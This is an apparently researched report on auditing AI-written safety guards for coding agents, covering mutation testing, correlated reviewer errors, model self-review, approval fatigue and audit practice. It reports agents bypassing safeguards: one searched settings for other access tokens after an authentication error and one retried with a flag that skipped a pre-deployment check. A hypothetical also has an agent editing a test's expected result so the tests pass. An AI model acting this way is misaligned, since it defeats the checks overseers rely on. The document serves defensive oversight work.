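An auditor can use mutation testing to measure how well the existing tests catch flaws, by deliberately adding flaws to a copy of the guard and rerunning the tests. In the Vyper compiler, for example, restoring the wrong order of lines brings back a serious flaw, but no functional test fails.

Suppose the invented guard comes with 20 default deny rules and 400 tests. One default rule allows edits inside the project folder, and one of the deny rules forbids edits to the guard's own rules file, which is in that folder. The auditor deletes this deny rule from the copy and runs the tests. All 400 pass, even though the allow rule would now let the agent rewrite its own restrictions.

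One of those tests is named "refuses edits to the rules file". The auditor reads it and finds that it creates its own short list of rules, including the deny rule, and checks that the guard enforces them. The test shows that the guard can enforce the deny rule, but not that the rules users receive include it.

A better test loads the default rules exactly as users get them, submits an edit to the rules file, and checks that the guard refuses and the file stays unchanged. The auditor runs it on the damaged copy, where it should fail, and again with the rule restored, where it should pass. A second test confirms that the guard still allows an edit to an ordinary project file, since a guard that refused everything would pass the first test.

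The auditor then removes each of the other 19 rules in turn, restoring the previous one each time. If the original tests fail after 14 of the 20 removals, they have detected 70% of them. The auditor then examines the six rules whose removal went undetected. In some cases, another rule may block the same calls, and the maintainers can decide whether to keep the duplicate. The remaining rules each need a test. If the tests take a minute to run, the whole process takes about 20 minutes of computer time, plus an hour or two of work on the six rules.

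The same method works on the code. The auditor can change the guard so that it checks allow rules before deny rules, returns "allow" after an error, or skips resolving links, and then see whether any test fails. Auditors have found flaws like each of these in real guards or sandboxes. A small guard has perhaps a few dozen places to make such changes, and existing tools can generate many of the changes.

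Mutation testing can't find a check that nobody wrote, because there is nothing to remove. A guard that never had a rule about its own settings file could still be unsafe even if its tests detected 100% of the removals.

### The Cloudflare OAuth library

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, published a library in 2025 that missed a check in this way despite expert review. The library implements OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one application limited access to an account elsewhere without sharing a password. Developers use it to control who can reach remote tools for AI agents, among other things. According to its README, Claude wrote most of the code, and security experts experienced with the relevant standards reviewed every line and checked it against those standards. Cloudflare kept many of the prompts in the project's public history.

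In May 2025, two vulnerabilities in Cloudflare's OAuth library became public. When a user approves access, an OAuth server sends the browser back to the application at a given address, with a code that the application exchanges for access. The server must check that the application registered this address, both when the user starts the process and when the application redeems the code. The library made only the second check, and the first is more important. According to the public record for this flaw, CVE-2025-4143, an attacker could in some circumstances have used it to impersonate a user. The other flaw, CVE-2025-4144, let an attacker bypass PKCE, an additional protection that ties the code to the application that requested it. Cloudflare fixed both.

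Neil Madden, a security engineer and the author of a book on API security, reviewed the library that June. He found the code fairly well organised but considered the tests far too limited for such a critical component. They covered basic functions, but he expected at least one test for everything the standard requires or forbids a server to do. The missing address check was one of those requirements.

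There is only weak evidence that the model was to blame for the missing check. According to the CVE record, the omission is a basic and well-known mistake, and the library's author knew about the requirement, thought about it during the design, and then forgot to make sure that the check was in the code. Programmers made this mistake in OAuth servers long before language models wrote any. People also write fixes that look right but are wrong. ITPro's *A quarter of security vulnerabilities are never fully fixed* reports that developers on a training platform failed in about a quarter of 805,663 attempts to repair flaws. Some of the failed repairs to access controls were cosmetic rewrites that left the vulnerability in place.

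AI authorship may still have contributed indirectly. A programmer who has a requirement in mind while writing code will often add the check then, whereas a reviewer has to notice that the check is missing from code that looks finished. The library did check the address in one place, which could easily have led a reader to think the requirement was met. But this is speculation, since nobody wrote the same library by hand for comparison. The review may well have removed worse flaws before publication.

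The case is stronger evidence about the method of review. Experts who knew the standard read every line, by Cloudflare's account, but did not notice that a required check was missing. They could have missed it in a colleague's code too. A buyer of a tool guard would therefore learn more from a list of its requirements, with a test for each, than from the share of its code that a model wrote.

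## Why is self-review weaker evidence, and how good can it be?

The two maintainers of the invented guard may well have found real flaws when they reviewed it with the model's help. But anyone who relies on the guard needs to know what this kind of review tends to miss, and whether a second review would miss the same things.

### Three causes of weakness

People who review software they built bring the same assumptions about the threat to the review. If they never thought of an attack, they didn't defend against it and won't look for the missing defence, which is probably why it took an outsider to report the approved-domain flaw in Cowork. This applies at least as much to a model that reviews its own output, because the same assumptions affect both the output and the review. Using a different model only partly solves this, because it was probably trained on much of the same public code and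 is usually given the builders' description of what the software is meant to stop.

Familiarity is a separate problem, because someone who knows what a line is supposed to do can easily read the intention instead of the code. The maintainers of an AI-written guard have less of this problem than most authors, since they have never read much of the code. A model's familiarity comes from the conversation in which it wrote the code, and a fresh session removes that. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested whether a fresh session makes a difference, using a set of 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. On a score that combines missed errors and false alarms, Claude Opus 4.6 got 27.1% when it reviewed its work in the same session and 28.6% in a new one, a difference that was not statistically significant. A fresh session is still worth using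 because it takes almost no extra effort, but it doesn't make the review independent.

The last cause is the reviewer's interest in the result. The maintainers want to release their guard, and a serious flaw means weeks of unpaid work. A model doesn't share these motives, but Song cites earlier research in which models favoured their own output and adjusted their answers to what the user seemed to want. A second model would not be reviewing its own output, but the maintainers still choose what to ask it and which of its findings to fix, so their interest can still affect the result.

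### The formula for two reviewers

Suppose one reviewer misses a share a of all flaws and another misses a share b. If their misses are unrelated, both miss a given flaw with probability ab. In general,

P(both miss) = ab + r√(a(1−a)b(1−b)),

where r is the correlation between their misses.

This follows from scoring each reviewer 1 for every flaw missed and 0 for every flaw found. The product of the two scores is 1 only if both missed the flaw, so the average product is the share of flaws that both miss. This average equals the product of the separate averages, ab, plus the covariance. The covariance is r times the product of the two standard deviations, and a score that is 1 with probability a and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(a(1−a)).

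If each reviewer misses 30% of flaws, the formula becomes 0.09 + 0.21r. Out of 100 flaws, one reviewer misses 30. A second reviewer brings this down to 9 if r = 0, but only to about 20 if r = 0.5. If r = 1, the second reviewer finds nothing new.

Correlation matters even more when the reviewers are good. If each misses 10% of flaws, two uncorrelated reviewers both miss one flaw in 100, while two with r = 0.5 both miss between five and six. A builder who multiplies two low miss rates can therefore badly underestimate how many flaws remain.

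### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority answer. Engineers of critical systems once hoped that teams working separately would make mistakes independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished.

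Knight and Leveson then ran one million further tests. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But in 1,255 tests at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Writing the programs at separate universities did not prevent this. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on all of those and 613 others. By the formula above, their correlation is about 0.59, the highest possible for two programs whose failure rates differ this much.

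The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a line in two ways. Knight and Leveson suggested two explanations other than the specification. Some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or testing may remove the mistakes only one person would make and leave the common ones. If the second explanation is right, the flaws that remain in a guard after it passes its tests are the ones a second reader is also likely to miss.

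The experiment used one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and it measured programming, not review. Supporters of N-version programming disputed it, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had claimed only that the method might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it was useless. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams work would do little to reduce the shared failures. The question has become practical again because language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes.

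### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore each miss fewer flaws, but a larger share of the flaws they miss may be the same.

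The 60% measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it is not the r in the formula, which depends on how often they are wrong together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If two reviewers each missed 30% of flaws and their errors had the study's average correlation of 0.77, they would both miss about 25 of every 100 flaws. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for code review, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, whereas any reviewer could find a flaw that is already in the code.

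Song's experiment is closer to the task. One session of Claude and one review by a different model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two sessions of Claude found 42.7%. This suggests that a different model catches errors that a second Claude session misses, but the other model may simply have been the better reviewer, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. A small, cheap model from another company was no better than Claude reviewing itself. Song is the only author and reports gaps in the records, including one run that he excluded because he could not confirm that its findings came from the model. The experiment needs to be repeated before anyone relies on the exact figures.

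### What models find in their own code

Song cites Huang and colleagues, who found in 2024 that models became less accurate when they tried to correct their answers without outside feedback, such as a test result. More recent models do better on code, though unevenly.

*Broken by Default* (2026) asked models to look for vulnerabilities in 89 samples of their own code, all of which an automated prover had already shown to be vulnerable. The models recognised 70 of them (79%), so they evidently had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it while writing. A builder who has never asked the model for a security review can therefore expect to gain a lot from the first one.

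An average can hide large differences between models. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) examined code that models had converted from Python 2 to Python 3, where the same division can give a different result. When asked whether their converted code still behaved like the original, the models caught about 68% of the changes overall, but one model missed every change it had made and another caught all of its own. In some reviews, the model correctly explained how division differs between Python 2 and Python 3, then concluded that nothing had changed. A maintainer could easily take the correct explanation as a sign that the conclusion is correct too.

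A reviewer that also edits the code can make it worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 solve 116 programming problems. They then gave each solution to one of the two models to review and, if necessary, rewrite. The reviewers could not run the code.

| Written by | Reviewed by | Correct before | Correct after | Solutions repaired | Solutions broken |
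|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Self-review helped GPT-5.5 considerably, repairing 21 of its 33 wrong solutions. It made no overall difference to Claude's results, and a second opinion from the model that was weaker at programming made results worse. The problems tested correctness, not security, and newer models have since replaced both models. But review also broke some correct solutions, which is a good reason to have a reviewing model report flaws without changing the code, so that someone can confirm each flaw before it is fixed. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) likewise describes a tendency to criticise correct code, which more elaborate instructions can make worse.

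### How good self-review can be

Models have improved quickly as reviewers. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* examined code that ChatGPT had written for real developers and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities. In October 2024, GPT-4o detected and repaired about half of them. By September 2025, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 detected 46, 44 and 45, and correctly repaired 42, 44 and 43, a repair rate of 75–80%. Stronger models have appeared since, so current rates may well be higher.

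However, the test left out any flaw that automated scanners missed, because the researchers found the 56 by running scanners over the code and then checking the warnings by hand. Scanners often fail to flag missing checks and wrong assumptions about who controls a file. The models also raised false alarms, in one case reporting several types of vulnerability in a single harmless line that wrote a message to a log.

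The best evidence for AI-assisted self-review comes from Wasmtime, a sandbox that runs untrusted programs in a format called WebAssembly and is supposed to keep them away from the rest of the machine. Its maintainers were already testing it continuously with generated input, and researchers had mathematically verified parts of its compiler. In spring 2026 the maintainers spent three weeks searching the code with language models. According to Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026), the release that followed fixed 12 vulnerabilities, three times as many as the project had announced in all of 2025. A user had come across one of them in ordinary use, and the search had found the other 11, including two critical ones that could let a program escape the sandbox.

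Two of the maintainers' explanations show why earlier checks missed some of these flaws. Three involved badly formed text, but the generated tests only checked how the software handled valid text. One critical flaw was in a part of the compiler that researchers had verified. The compiler had changed since then and the mathematical model had not, so the proof no longer applied to the code in use. When the maintainers updated the model, the verification found the same flaw. In terms of the formula, the AI search's correlation with the older methods was low enough for it to find flaws they had missed, even though the same people ran it.

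The maintainers' review also had three advantages that most self-review lacks. Their software tried to reproduce each suspected flaw, which removed most of the guesswork about false alarms. Experts who knew the compiler directed the models to its most delicate parts. Wasmtime publishes the guarantees its sandbox is meant to give, so the maintainers had a standard to check against. The maintainers of the invented guard could do all of this on a small scale, though they would have to write down their guarantees first.

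The search produced fewer new findings after the first week and none after the second. But *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-30* (Crichton, 2026) announced further security fixes for 30 April, three weeks after the big release, all for flaws of moderate severity or lower. They included a fix to the version 36 series, which predates the search, so at least one of the flaws was probably in the code while the models were searching it, although one of the April fixes could have introduced it. The search had concentrated on the most sensitive parts of the code and may not have covered the part that contained the flaw.

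### One model as builder and auditor

*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes EVOLVE, a system that writes and audits its own guards. When an agent plans a risky action, a model writes a short Python function that examines the action and returns "true" if it detects a danger. The system merges this function with any similar one it already has, runs the result in a sandbox, and passes it to an "auditor". The auditor checks for logic errors and ten common types of vulnerability, such as command injection or secrets written to a log. It can repair a flawed function up to three times. The system adds functions that pass to a library for later use and discards the rest.

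The builder and the auditor are the same language model with different instructions, although the paper calls this audit independent. The auditor has a separate task and sees evidence from running the function, so it is better placed to judge the code than a model that only rereads its own work. It still shares the builder's assumptions. In some settings, the model only simulates running the function, so the evidence comes from the same model that wrote the code.

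The audit did reduce the flaws it looked for. Four security researchers who had not helped to develop EVOLVE examined 360 functions from before the repairs and another 360 from afterwards, without knowing the auditor's verdicts. They found flaws in 86 of the first group (24%) and 26 of the second (7%). The model had produced the 86 flawed functions despite instructions to avoid all ten types of flaw, so a separate review was more effective than a warning in advance.

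The auditor missed 12 of the 86 flawed functions (14%) before repair and 6 of the 26 (23%) afterwards. With so few cases, the rise could be due to chance. But some rise is likely in any such loop, because the auditor repairs the flaws it recognises and leaves the ones it misses.

The human reviewers used the same list of ten flaw types as the auditor, so the comparison can't reveal flaws that the list leaves out. In one published example, a function was meant to stop agents from emailing medical data without protection. After the audit, the function no longer risked writing private details to a log, and one of its search patterns was more accurate. But both versions treated a word such as "encrypt" in the description of the action as evidence that the email was protected, without checking whether it was actually encrypted. An outside auditor would probably have started by asking whether the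 function could detect encryption.

### What further rounds of review add

Builders often repeat a self-review until it finds nothing more. Suppose a guard has 100 flaws, 20 of which the reviewer will never recognise. In each round, the reviewer has a 12.5% chance of missing each of the other 80, so its overall miss rate in the first round is 30%, as in the earlier example. Also suppose the builders fix everything the reviewer reports without introducing new flaws.

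| Round | New flaws found | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30 |
| 2 | 9 | 21 |
| 3 | 1 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | 20 |

The builders see 70, 9, 1 and 0, which looks like a guard that is almost free of flaws. The zero means only that this reviewer, asked this question, has nothing left to report. It would look exactly the same if there were no flaws left or if there were 50 of a type the reviewer doesn't recognise. (The first two rounds here have a correlation of about 0.58, so the example is no more extreme than Knight and Leveson's two programs.)

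In practice, repeated rounds of review usually go less smoothly. Song cites his own earlier experiment, in which repeated review raised false alarms by 62% without finding more errors. If the model also edits the code, each round can add flaws, as happened in Shukla and colleagues' tests.

The first round or two of self-review are therefore well worth doing, and they save an outside auditor from spending paid time on flaws that a model could have found overnight. After that, builders gain more by changing the review than by repeating it. They can use a strong model from another company, run the code instead of reading it, or plant a few flaws of each type to learn which types the reviewer misses.

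None of these changes helps much with a threat nobody has considered. If the maintainers of the invented guard assume that the user wrote the settings in the project folder, and their model's review rests on the same assumption, the model can confirm in every round that the guard reads those settings correctly. Someone else has to ask what happens if a stranger wrote them.

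## Where do manual checkpoints help, and where do they fail?

A manual checkpoint stops work until a person has examined something and approved it. This at least sets a time to ask the questions that self-review tends to miss.

Checkpoints during a guard's development are very different from approval prompts while an agent runs. The maintainers of the invented guard may approve a change to its default rules twice a month. They can spend an hour on each change, and their decision affects everyone who installs the guard. The user of a running agent may approve dozens of shell commands a day, with a few seconds for each, and a mistake usually affects only what that user's account can reach.

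### Where the maintainers should decide

The table places six checkpoints in the development of the invented guard.

| Checkpoint | What the maintainers decide | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Which attackers the guard should stop, and which it leaves to other software | A page listing each attacker and what that attacker can write or change |
| Statement of what must never happen | Whether the list is complete and still right | Each entry beside the code that prevents it and the test that tries it |
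| Enforcement code or default rules | Whether the new version allows anything that the old one refused | The change by itself, and every recorded tool call that now gets a different decision |
| Tests | Whether a test that changed was wrong or just in the way | The old and new expected results side by side, with a reason |
| New dependency | Whether the package is worth the risk | Its publisher, what it can reach, and how much code would replace it |
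| Release | Whether users will get the code that the maintainers reviewed | A match between the reviewed version and the finished package, and a list of known flaws |

The agent can prepare most of the last column. SRLabs recommends using AI to list and map the parts of a system, but wants people to be responsible for the threat model and to judge how serious a flaw is.

Suppose users complain that the guard prompts for approval of a common build command too often. The agent widens an allow rule. One test then fails because its expected result is a prompt, so the agent changes the expected result to "allow", and all 400 tests pass. A maintainer who reads only the agent's summary will probably accept the change. But at the checkpoint, the maintainer also sees the result of running 3,000 recorded tool calls through the old and new versions of the guard. The decision differs for 40 calls, of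 which 38 are the build command and two write outside the project folder. A person can review 40 calls in 15 minutes, and those two are easy to notice.

Changes to tests also need a checkpoint, because an agent that has to make the tests pass can change either the code or the tests. Tests that someone else wrote from the list of forbidden events should be in a folder the agent can't edit.

Perhaps 1,500 of the guard's 6,000 lines need a manual checkpoint, because they parse commands, apply rules or handle errors. Most of the rest prints help text and formats output. If the maintainers keep the critical lines in one folder, any change there can trigger the checkpoint automatically, so they don't have to rely on the agent's description of what it changed.

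### Keeping the agent from approving its own work

Maintainers who merely intend to review everything will sometimes skip a review. SRLabs cites a 2026 survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools. In that survey, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it.

The code hosting service can enforce the checkpoint. Most let a project protect its main branch, the version it releases from, so that a change can enter only after a named person approves it. They can also require particular reviewers for particular folders. An approval should lapse if the change is edited afterwards, so that the agent can't add a line nobody has seen. The protected files should include the list of reviewers and the scripts that run the tests, because editing either could disable the checkpoint. The rules should also apply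 to administrators, since both maintainers probably are administrators.

These rules don't help if the agent works through a maintainer's account, because the hosting service can't distinguish the agent's approval from the maintainer's. The agent needs its own account, which can push to its own branch and propose changes but can't approve or merge them, alter the rules, or publish a release. The maintainers also have to keep their credentials out of the agent's reach, for example behind a proxy like the one in Claude Code on the web.

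Agents look for ways around such limits even without an attacker. Anthropic gives two examples adapted from its internal incident log. In one, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching settings for other access tokens. In the other, a pre-deployment check failed, and the agent retried with an option that skipped the check. Auto mode's default rules cover both cases, as well as pushes to the main branch and changes to the agent's own permissions. These rules rely on a classifier to recognise such actions, whereas separate credentials do not.

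Auto mode also depends on human review more than its users may realise. Its classifier doesn't check file edits inside the project, partly because users can review them through version control. If the maintainers merge those edits unread, neither the classifier nor a person has checked them.

Repository rules leave one gap. When the agent's account proposes a change, the hosting service lets the maintainer who wrote the prompt approve it, even though that person is close to being its author. To close this gap, the two maintainers can agree that whichever of them didn't write the prompt approves changes to enforcement code.

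A checkpoint is too weak for some files. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends that an agent never be able to change its own configuration files, even with the user's approval. The user has to edit them by hand. The guidance also recommends company-wide bans that no user can override, and a new approval for each exception to the sandbox's limits. In the invented guard, only a person should be able to edit the rules file. This is slightly inconvenient, but users probably don't change their rules often.

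### What a 93% approval rate does not prove

Anthropic first reported that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August 2026 it put the rate at 97%. The company treats these figures as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

That may well be right, but a high approval rate can't prove it. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 prompts, five of which are dangerous. A careful user refuses those five and 65 others that are harmless but unwanted, while a careless user refuses 70 at random and most likely catches none of the five. Both approve 93%. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably routine, and if nearly all are harmless, even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

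The rate also excludes actions users were never asked about. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. People probably read plans more closely, but they also have more reasons to reject a plan, such as preferring a simpler approach, so the gap doesn't measure attention alone. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

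A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use a coding environment and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue can explain only part of this result, because roughly five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and developers protecting their own files might do considerably better. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the people who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic published the study to support making auto mode the default.

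### Why people approve without looking

Many approval prompts give users little information for judging an action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, which non-technical users typically can't assess. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a routine-looking command that runs everything in a project's setup script. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 incident reports in that study, and in 80 of those the user had approved actions automatically.

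Developers who review code carefully may still approve agent actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after adjustment for how much they used agents. The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their own habits, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Still, a buyer shouldn't assume that a team with strict code review also reads its approval prompts closely.

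Developers who inspected the line-by-line differences in code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without looking. Wu and colleagues suggest that these differences give people something concrete to check. The list of changed decisions in the invented guard has the same purpose.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise with experience, from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

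Interrupting the agent can work for mistakes that someone can undo, but it comes too late once a file has left the machine. Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with danger. In the same data, the most common reason was to give the agent missing context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

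A sandbox reduces the number of decisions people have to make. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% in internal use. That figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. But a mistaken approval does less harm inside a well-built sandbox, which may matter more.

### More changes than people can review

Code review can fail much as approval prompts do if an agent produces changes faster than people can read them. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling each engineer's output with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepted). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active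 developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The total had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer had doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a reviewing person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These shares understate the change because the total number of pull requests had tripled. The number that no person reviewed went from 11% of the old total to 32% of a total three times as large, roughly a ninefold increase. By the same arithmetic, the number that received a written comment rose by about two-thirds, so people weren't reviewing less, but the total grew faster.

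The company's merge and revert rates hardly showed this. He and colleagues call the merge rate "essentially flat", although it fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of changes that reversed an earlier one declined slightly. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up. A steady merge rate means little if review has become more lenient. Revert rates are especially weak evidence of quality in security software, because a team reverts a change only after someone notices a problem, and a guard that ignores a deny rule for one unusual kind of command can still work perfectly for every honest user.

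These numbers come from one company that welcomed AI and did not limit spending on commercial coding tools, so they may not apply to a project with two maintainers. But the maintainers have a worse version of the same problem, because they can't easily recruit more reviewers. He and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance which changes may be merged without human review, and to monitor which code people no longer read. The maintainers could keep a simple record of when a person last read each file in the enforcement folder, and delay the next release if the agent has since changed a file that nobody has reread.

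### Testing the reviewers with planted defects

The best way to find out what a checkpoint catches is to send known defects through it. Mutation testing checks a guard's tests this way, by adding defects to the guard's code. The same kinds of defects can be used to test the people who review changes.

Someone who won't be reviewing, perhaps an outside contributor, prepares 20 proposed changes with one known defect in each. The defects include a deny rule that no longer applies, an error that leads to "allow", a test that checks less than before, and a new package from an unknown publisher. This person mixes the 20 with sound changes over a couple of months, so that refusing everything doesn't look like good reviewing. The maintainers agree to the exercise beforehand but don't know which changes are planted. A separate block keeps all 20 out of any release, whatever the reviewers decide, and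 the person who planted them reveals each defect right after the decision.

Suppose the maintainers catch 14 of the 20, or 70%. With so few defects, the true rate could be quite different. If each defect has the same probability p of being caught, and the catches are independent, the chance of exactly k catches is

P(k) = C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k),

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k defects out of 20. The lower end of the 95% interval is the value of p at which 14 or more catches would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the value at which 14 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. This gives an interval of about 46% to 88%, so the checkpoint might miss one defect in eight or more than half of them.

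To narrow the interval to about ten points either way, the maintainers would need around 80 defects, which is a lot for a small project. If a new review procedure raises the score from 14 to 17, chance could easily explain the increase. The six misses may be more useful than the percentage. If four of them were weakened tests, the maintainers would know which part of the display to improve.

The result applies only to the kinds of defect that someone thought to plant. Reviewers who know about the exercise will probably read more carefully than usual, so the everyday detection rate may be lower.

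### Do checkpoints only slow the work down?

Developers often object that manual checkpoints take time and catch little. They do take time. Anthropic reports that business customers' developers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, although they may differ from other developers in other ways. The evidence above also gives some support to the claim that checkpoints catch little on routine prompts.

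But maintainers can reserve manual checkpoints for selected changes. Suppose the agent proposes 40 changes a month to the invented guard, six of which affect enforcement code, default rules, tests or dependencies, and the maintainers have four and a half hours to review them. If they review all 40 equally, each gets just under seven minutes. If they leave the other 34 to automated checks, each of the six gets 45 minutes.

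Suppose also that a seven-minute review catches 20% of serious flaws and a 45-minute review catches 70%. Giving only the six important changes the longer review catches 0.7s of all serious flaws, where s is the share found in those changes. This is better than reviewing everything quickly if s is above 2/7, or about 29%. In a tool guard, s is probably much higher, since a mistake in the help text can't normally let a forbidden command through. These catch rates are invented, but the maintainers could replace them with their own results from planted defects.

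The calculation also shows that the plan can fail if the maintainers put the checkpoints in the wrong places, because s then falls and careful reading doesn't help. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation of approval prompts for agents, in which each prompt makes the user more likely to approve the next one. When the system prompted the user only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, and 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions that no longer triggered a prompt. The fatigue in the simulation was an assumption, and other assumptions changed which policy did best.

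A fixed limit sometimes works better than asking a person for approval. In the same study, an attack that split one payment into many small ones always succeeded when the policy set no limit on the total, because no single payment triggered an approval request. The attack never succeeded when the total was limited.

Developers seem willing to accept checkpoints before high-risk changes. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted an agent to stop and check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code.

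Urgent security fixes are harder because users stay exposed while a fix waits for review, and almost every such fix changes enforcement code. The maintainers could let either of them release an urgent fix after one review if the other examines it within two days. They should agree in advance on what counts as urgent.

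## How is an audit carried out, and how long does its result hold?

Even effective manual checkpoints rely on the maintainers' judgement. An audit adds an outsider's judgement for a few weeks, usually for a fee. Because the time is short, much of the result depends on what the auditor and maintainers agree on before the auditor reads the code.

### Agreeing on the work

An audit should start from a written threat model, because without one the builders and auditors may not agree on what counts as a flaw. The builders can draft the model, but the auditors should be free to add attackers to it.

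The scope then sets which parts the auditors examine. OSTIF, the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, is a non-profit that organises audits of open-source software. It concluded from its first 50 or so audits that trying to review too much on a limited budget gives weak results.

Both sides also have to agree on one fixed version of the code to audit. In *Smart Contract Audit*, Sigma Prime asks clients for an exact commit, the identifier of one saved state of the code, instead of a branch that changes every day. Fixing the version is especially important for AI-written code, since an agent can replace a thousand lines in an afternoon. The maintainers can keep working during the audit as long as they use a separate branch.

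The auditors need the source code, the documentation, test accounts and a running copy installed the way users install it. Trail of Bits, an American security firm, collects such material before an engagement begins, according to its *Software Assurance*. Some clients prefer to withhold the source so that the test resembles a real attack. Withholding it usually wastes money, because real attackers can spend months working out what the auditors could have read on the first day.

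### Saying what a setup does not defend against

Builders are often reluctant to list the attacks their software won't stop. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* shows how to write such a list. It documents a Claude Code configuration for projects that handle security reports before publication.

Magpie's developers say the setup should prevent an agent from reading credentials it doesn't need, obeying a malicious request in an incoming report, or starting a program that inherits keys from the user's shell. They say it does not cover an attacker who already knows that the project folder contains a secret, data that leaves through a permitted content-delivery network, or a malicious MCP server that the user has installed. For each of these threats, they suggest something the user can do, such as checking the installed MCP servers every quarter. They describe the rules that block particular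 commands as advisory and the network allowlist as the stronger control.

An auditor of this setup could focus on the three promises instead of rediscovering the documented gaps. A team that keeps passwords in its project folder would learn from the list that it needs more protection than this setup provides.

The list is only the builders' own account, so it isn't evidence that the promises hold. Auditors should also question the exclusions. If a tool guard excluded everything an agent does through the shell, the remaining promises would be worth very little.

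### Reading and testing

Heuse's *OpenVPN 2.7 security audit* describes an audit in unusual detail. Over 16 weeks, four researchers at SRLabs examined release candidates of OpenVPN, a widely used program for private network connections. They first worked with the developers to map its components and trust boundaries and to list specific attacks, rating each for feasibility and severity. They used these ratings to decide which functions to read most closely.

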